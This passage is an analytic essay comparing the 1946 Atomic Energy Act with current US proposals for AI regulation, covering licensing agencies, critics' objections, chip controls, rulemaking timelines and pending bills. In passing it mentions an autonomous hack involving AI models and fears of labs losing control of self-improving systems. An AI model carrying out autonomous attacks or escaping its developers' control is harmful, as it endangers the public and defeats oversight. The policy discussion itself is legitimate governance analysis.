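Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work, as a model for regulating AI. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he pointed out that nuclear energy has the NRC, electricity has the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and aviation has the Federal Aviation Administration. He wants an AI agency that has real safety standards and is stronger than the existing office in the Commerce Department. He also said that refusing to use AI would be like refusing to use electricity or nuclear technology.

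Khanna's three examples all regulate industries that private companies mostly own. His proposal therefore resembles the system after 1954 more than the monopoly of 1946, and Congress could adopt it without taking anybody's property.

The usual objection is that the NRC is an example to avoid. The Abundance Institute's *The New Atomic Age* (2025) blames outdated regulation, not the technology itself, for the troubles of nuclear power. Regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at the smallest doses, and they require plants to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable. The institute argues that together these rules lead to ever more safety requirements, because any money operators save makes another measure look affordable. It also considers the NRC's rules unsuited to small and advanced reactors, and says that recent laws meant to fix this have not yet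 made enough difference.

The institute's own example, the Connecticut Yankee reactor, complicates the argument. The reactor took about five years and about $1 billion in today's money to build, and it opened in 1968 under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Federal licensing evidently did not prevent fast, cheap construction, so the complaint must be about how strictly the later agency did its job.

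CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues instead that public backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union derailed the nuclear industry, and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. The two explanations overlap, because some of the costly regulation was a response to Three Mile Island. Companies were also reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s, before either the accidents or the NRC, because the electricity cost too much. An AI agency could well produce the treadmill if it copied the rule on radiation doses and demanded every safety measure a company could afford, but Khanna's comparison does not commit him to such a rule.

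### The critics' case

Gibbons's more basic objection is that the nuclear comparison directs attention to the wrong dangers. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a government launches it, whereas the damage from an AI model comes after a company has released it and other people have used it for cyberattacks, market manipulation, disinformation or biological weapons. She quotes two writers in *Foreign Affairs* who argue that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

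This is a strong argument against modelling AI law on the control of bombs. It is a weaker argument against the comparison with the 1946 Act, because much of the Act concerned what private people could do with materials and information before any weapon existed. Still, the Act kept fissionable material away from the public, while AI companies make their money by giving the public access to their systems.

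Gibbons does find one useful likeness between nuclear weapons and AI. The President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Many Americans are uncomfortable with both. The 1946 Act offers little help with this problem, because Congress left the decision to use the bomb to the executive branch. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and she is not arguing for inaction.

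Other critics doubt that regulators could identify what they were regulating. The Commission had a much easier task because it could weigh plutonium. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons. The framework attached duties to "severe risk" without defining it, and left a government office to work out the measurements later with help from the companies it would be measuring.

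According to the same critique, if Congress cancelled state AI laws at once but took years to build a federal system, neither would be in force in the meantime. In 1946, by contrast, wartime controls on uranium stayed in force until the Commission had written its own rules.

Zhang and Henderson think the Act may already apply to AI, but they doubt that secrecy is the right tool. They suggest that if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, governments might do better to focus on what people do with the knowledge. For nuclear weapons this would mean guarding uranium and plutonium, which was always the stronger part of the 1946 system, but for cyberattacks there may be no such material to guard.

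Berger put the bluntest objection to Herskovitz, that people can't write controls for something smarter than themselves. Herskovitz replied that we still live here. Neither remark settles much. A law can restrict the companies that build and run a system even if nobody understands everything it might do, but the objection would be more serious if the companies lost control of it.

### How closely the technologies match

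The 1946 Act was designed for atomic energy as it stood at the time. Five features of that technology made the Act's rules workable, and AI shares some of them much more than others.

Every atomic bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium, which took enormous plants to produce. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States already requires licences to export the best of them to China. This is the closest parallel between the two technologies, but controls on chips are easier to get round. After the export rules of October 2022, the chip company Nvidia modified its leading A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions to China, until the government restricted those too a year later. A bomb-maker cannot redesign plutonium to avoid controls in this way. As algorithms improve, developers can also do more with fewer chips, whereas a bomb needs a minimum amount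 of fissile material to sustain a chain reaction.

The government built the atomic industry with public money, and Millikin used that fact effectively to defend the patent rules. Khanna makes a related argument for AI in *We need new tech social contract*. He writes that public and philanthropic money paid for early research at Dartmouth, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, including a Stanford project that helped lead to Google. This supports asking the companies for something in return, as Khanna does, but it is much weaker support for public ownership. Governments and foundations had also paid for a lot of physics research before 1939, but Congress claimed the plants because the Army had paid for them.

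The two cases differ most in who owned the technology at the start. In 1946 the government already had nearly all the fissionable material, so public ownership cost almost nobody anything. Deseret News counts five American companies that have probably passed the ATOMIC Act's computing threshold. If Congress took their models, the Constitution would require the government to pay just compensation, and the bill would be immense. The companies would also have strong reason to fight the law in court. Nearly all the AI proposals suggest licences and inspections instead, which would avoid most of this expense and litigation.

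Civilian and military uses are hard to separate in both fields. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Groves had told the senators that the uses of atomic energy were hard to separate, and this was the main reason for strict control in 1946. But the civilian atomic industry did not yet exist, so keeping it closed did little harm for several years. Businesses and the public already depend on AI, and Congress could not impose a similar wait without taking something away from them.

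Knowledge could be copied in 1946 too, as the spy cases showed, but a country that stole a bomb design still had to build reactors and separation plants. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Mark and Scher note that weights can be copied and distributed at will. Caprio claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek gained capability without stealing weights, by putting millions of questions to American models and learning from the answers.

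This last difference makes secrecy less likely to endure, but it also strengthens the case for checking a model before release. Zhang and Henderson point out that a company cannot take back weights once it has published them, and Judge Warren relied on the same reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article.

### Ten months in 1946 and ten months now

Truman signed the Act 302 days after he asked Congress for a law. Atomic technology changed very little in that time. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford went on making small quantities of the same materials, and no private company was close to building a reactor. The law therefore still suited the technology when it passed, even after ten months of debate.

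AI is moving much faster. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would grow to more than two and a half times its starting value in 302 days, or to roughly ten times if the doubling time fell to three months. The finding covers only software tasks, and the trend may not continue. Even so, what a senator learned in autumn about AI's abilities would be badly out of date by the following summer.

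After Congress passed a law, an agency would still have to write the rules, and Mark and Scher describe how long that normally takes for a major rule. White House officials may review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. An agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more companies also needs separate approval.

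| Process | Days |
|---|---|
| Truman's request for a law to his signature, 1945–46 | 302 |
| Introduction of McMahon's bill to signature | 224 |
| Reviews and public comment on one major rule, without drafting time | Up to 240; 360 if a complex rule needs the longest comment period |
| Approval to collect information from companies | 208 by Mark and Scher's total; 268 if one adds up all the steps they list |

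An AI agency could therefore spend as long on a single rule as Congress spent on McMahon's entire bill. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps. Congress could do this, and existing law already makes exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs. But the steps exist so that the people a rule affects can object to it, and an agency that skipped them would be harder to hold to account. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists had complained of the same lack of accountability in the May–Johnson bill.

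*AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, from the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes a different way to keep up with the technology. Liccardo thinks a fixed safety standard is a poor fit for a technology that changes quickly. Under his plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would identify the industry's best current practices and raise the standard as they improved. A company that met the standard would be shielded from liability under state law for that type of risk. This would probably be faster than writing rules, but it would tie the standard to what companies already do, so it would give little protection if even the best of them were taking a serious risk.

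Congress has so far moved more slowly on AI than it did on atomic energy. By June 2026 the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had spent more than eight months in committee, longer than McMahon's bill took to become law. That month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would set some federal rules and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. According to ArcaMax, the draft appeared days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* noted that Congress was already running out of time to act in 2026.

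Events then overtook the draft, as the Ottawa spy case had overtaken the Senate's hearings. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (Office of Rep. Lieu) describes how news of an autonomous hack involving OpenAI's models led members to demand incident reports and compulsory testing. The White House had clamped down on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic without waiting for a new law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found members more willing to regulate but suggested that the process might not be quick.

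The delay has several causes besides the difficulty of the subject. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a President who prefers light regulation could veto any bill, and argues that Congress should therefore pass a modest one. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress, instead of the states, to act decisively now. In 1946, by contrast, Truman was asking for a law, and the two parties disagreed much less about whether to have one.

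The best answer to the complaint that Congress is too slow is that it can decide some things in advance. Khanna is planning a bill that would do this, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, citing CNBC, it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. The 1946 Act similarly banned sharing industrial information abroad until Congress declared international safeguards effective. Under both, the activity stays banned by default, even if Congress is slow to act.

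The 1946 ban also shows how Khanna's bill could go wrong. Congress never made the declaration and instead added exceptions to the ban, starting in 1951. Under Khanna's bill, someone would have to decide that the safeguards were good enough, and would face the same temptation to wait. The bill would also need a workable definition of self-improving AI, which the Institute for Security and Technology says is one of the things nobody can yet measure. A narrow definition might miss the danger, but a loose one might cover ordinary work at every large laboratory, because AI already helps with AI research.

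A computing threshold is much easier to measure, but it goes out of date. If better algorithms let companies train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing, a model that once needed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall well below the ATOMIC Act's threshold. Congress could let an agency adjust the number, but the law would have to grant that power clearly.

The complaint that debate is too slow therefore applies more strongly to detailed technical rules, which Congress would be unwise to write into a statute anyway, than to basic powers. An inspector's right to enter a laboratory, a company's duty to report an accident and an agency's power to halt a release do not depend on which model is the latest. The Joint Committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" was still useful in 1960, even though nuclear weapons had changed greatly since 1946.
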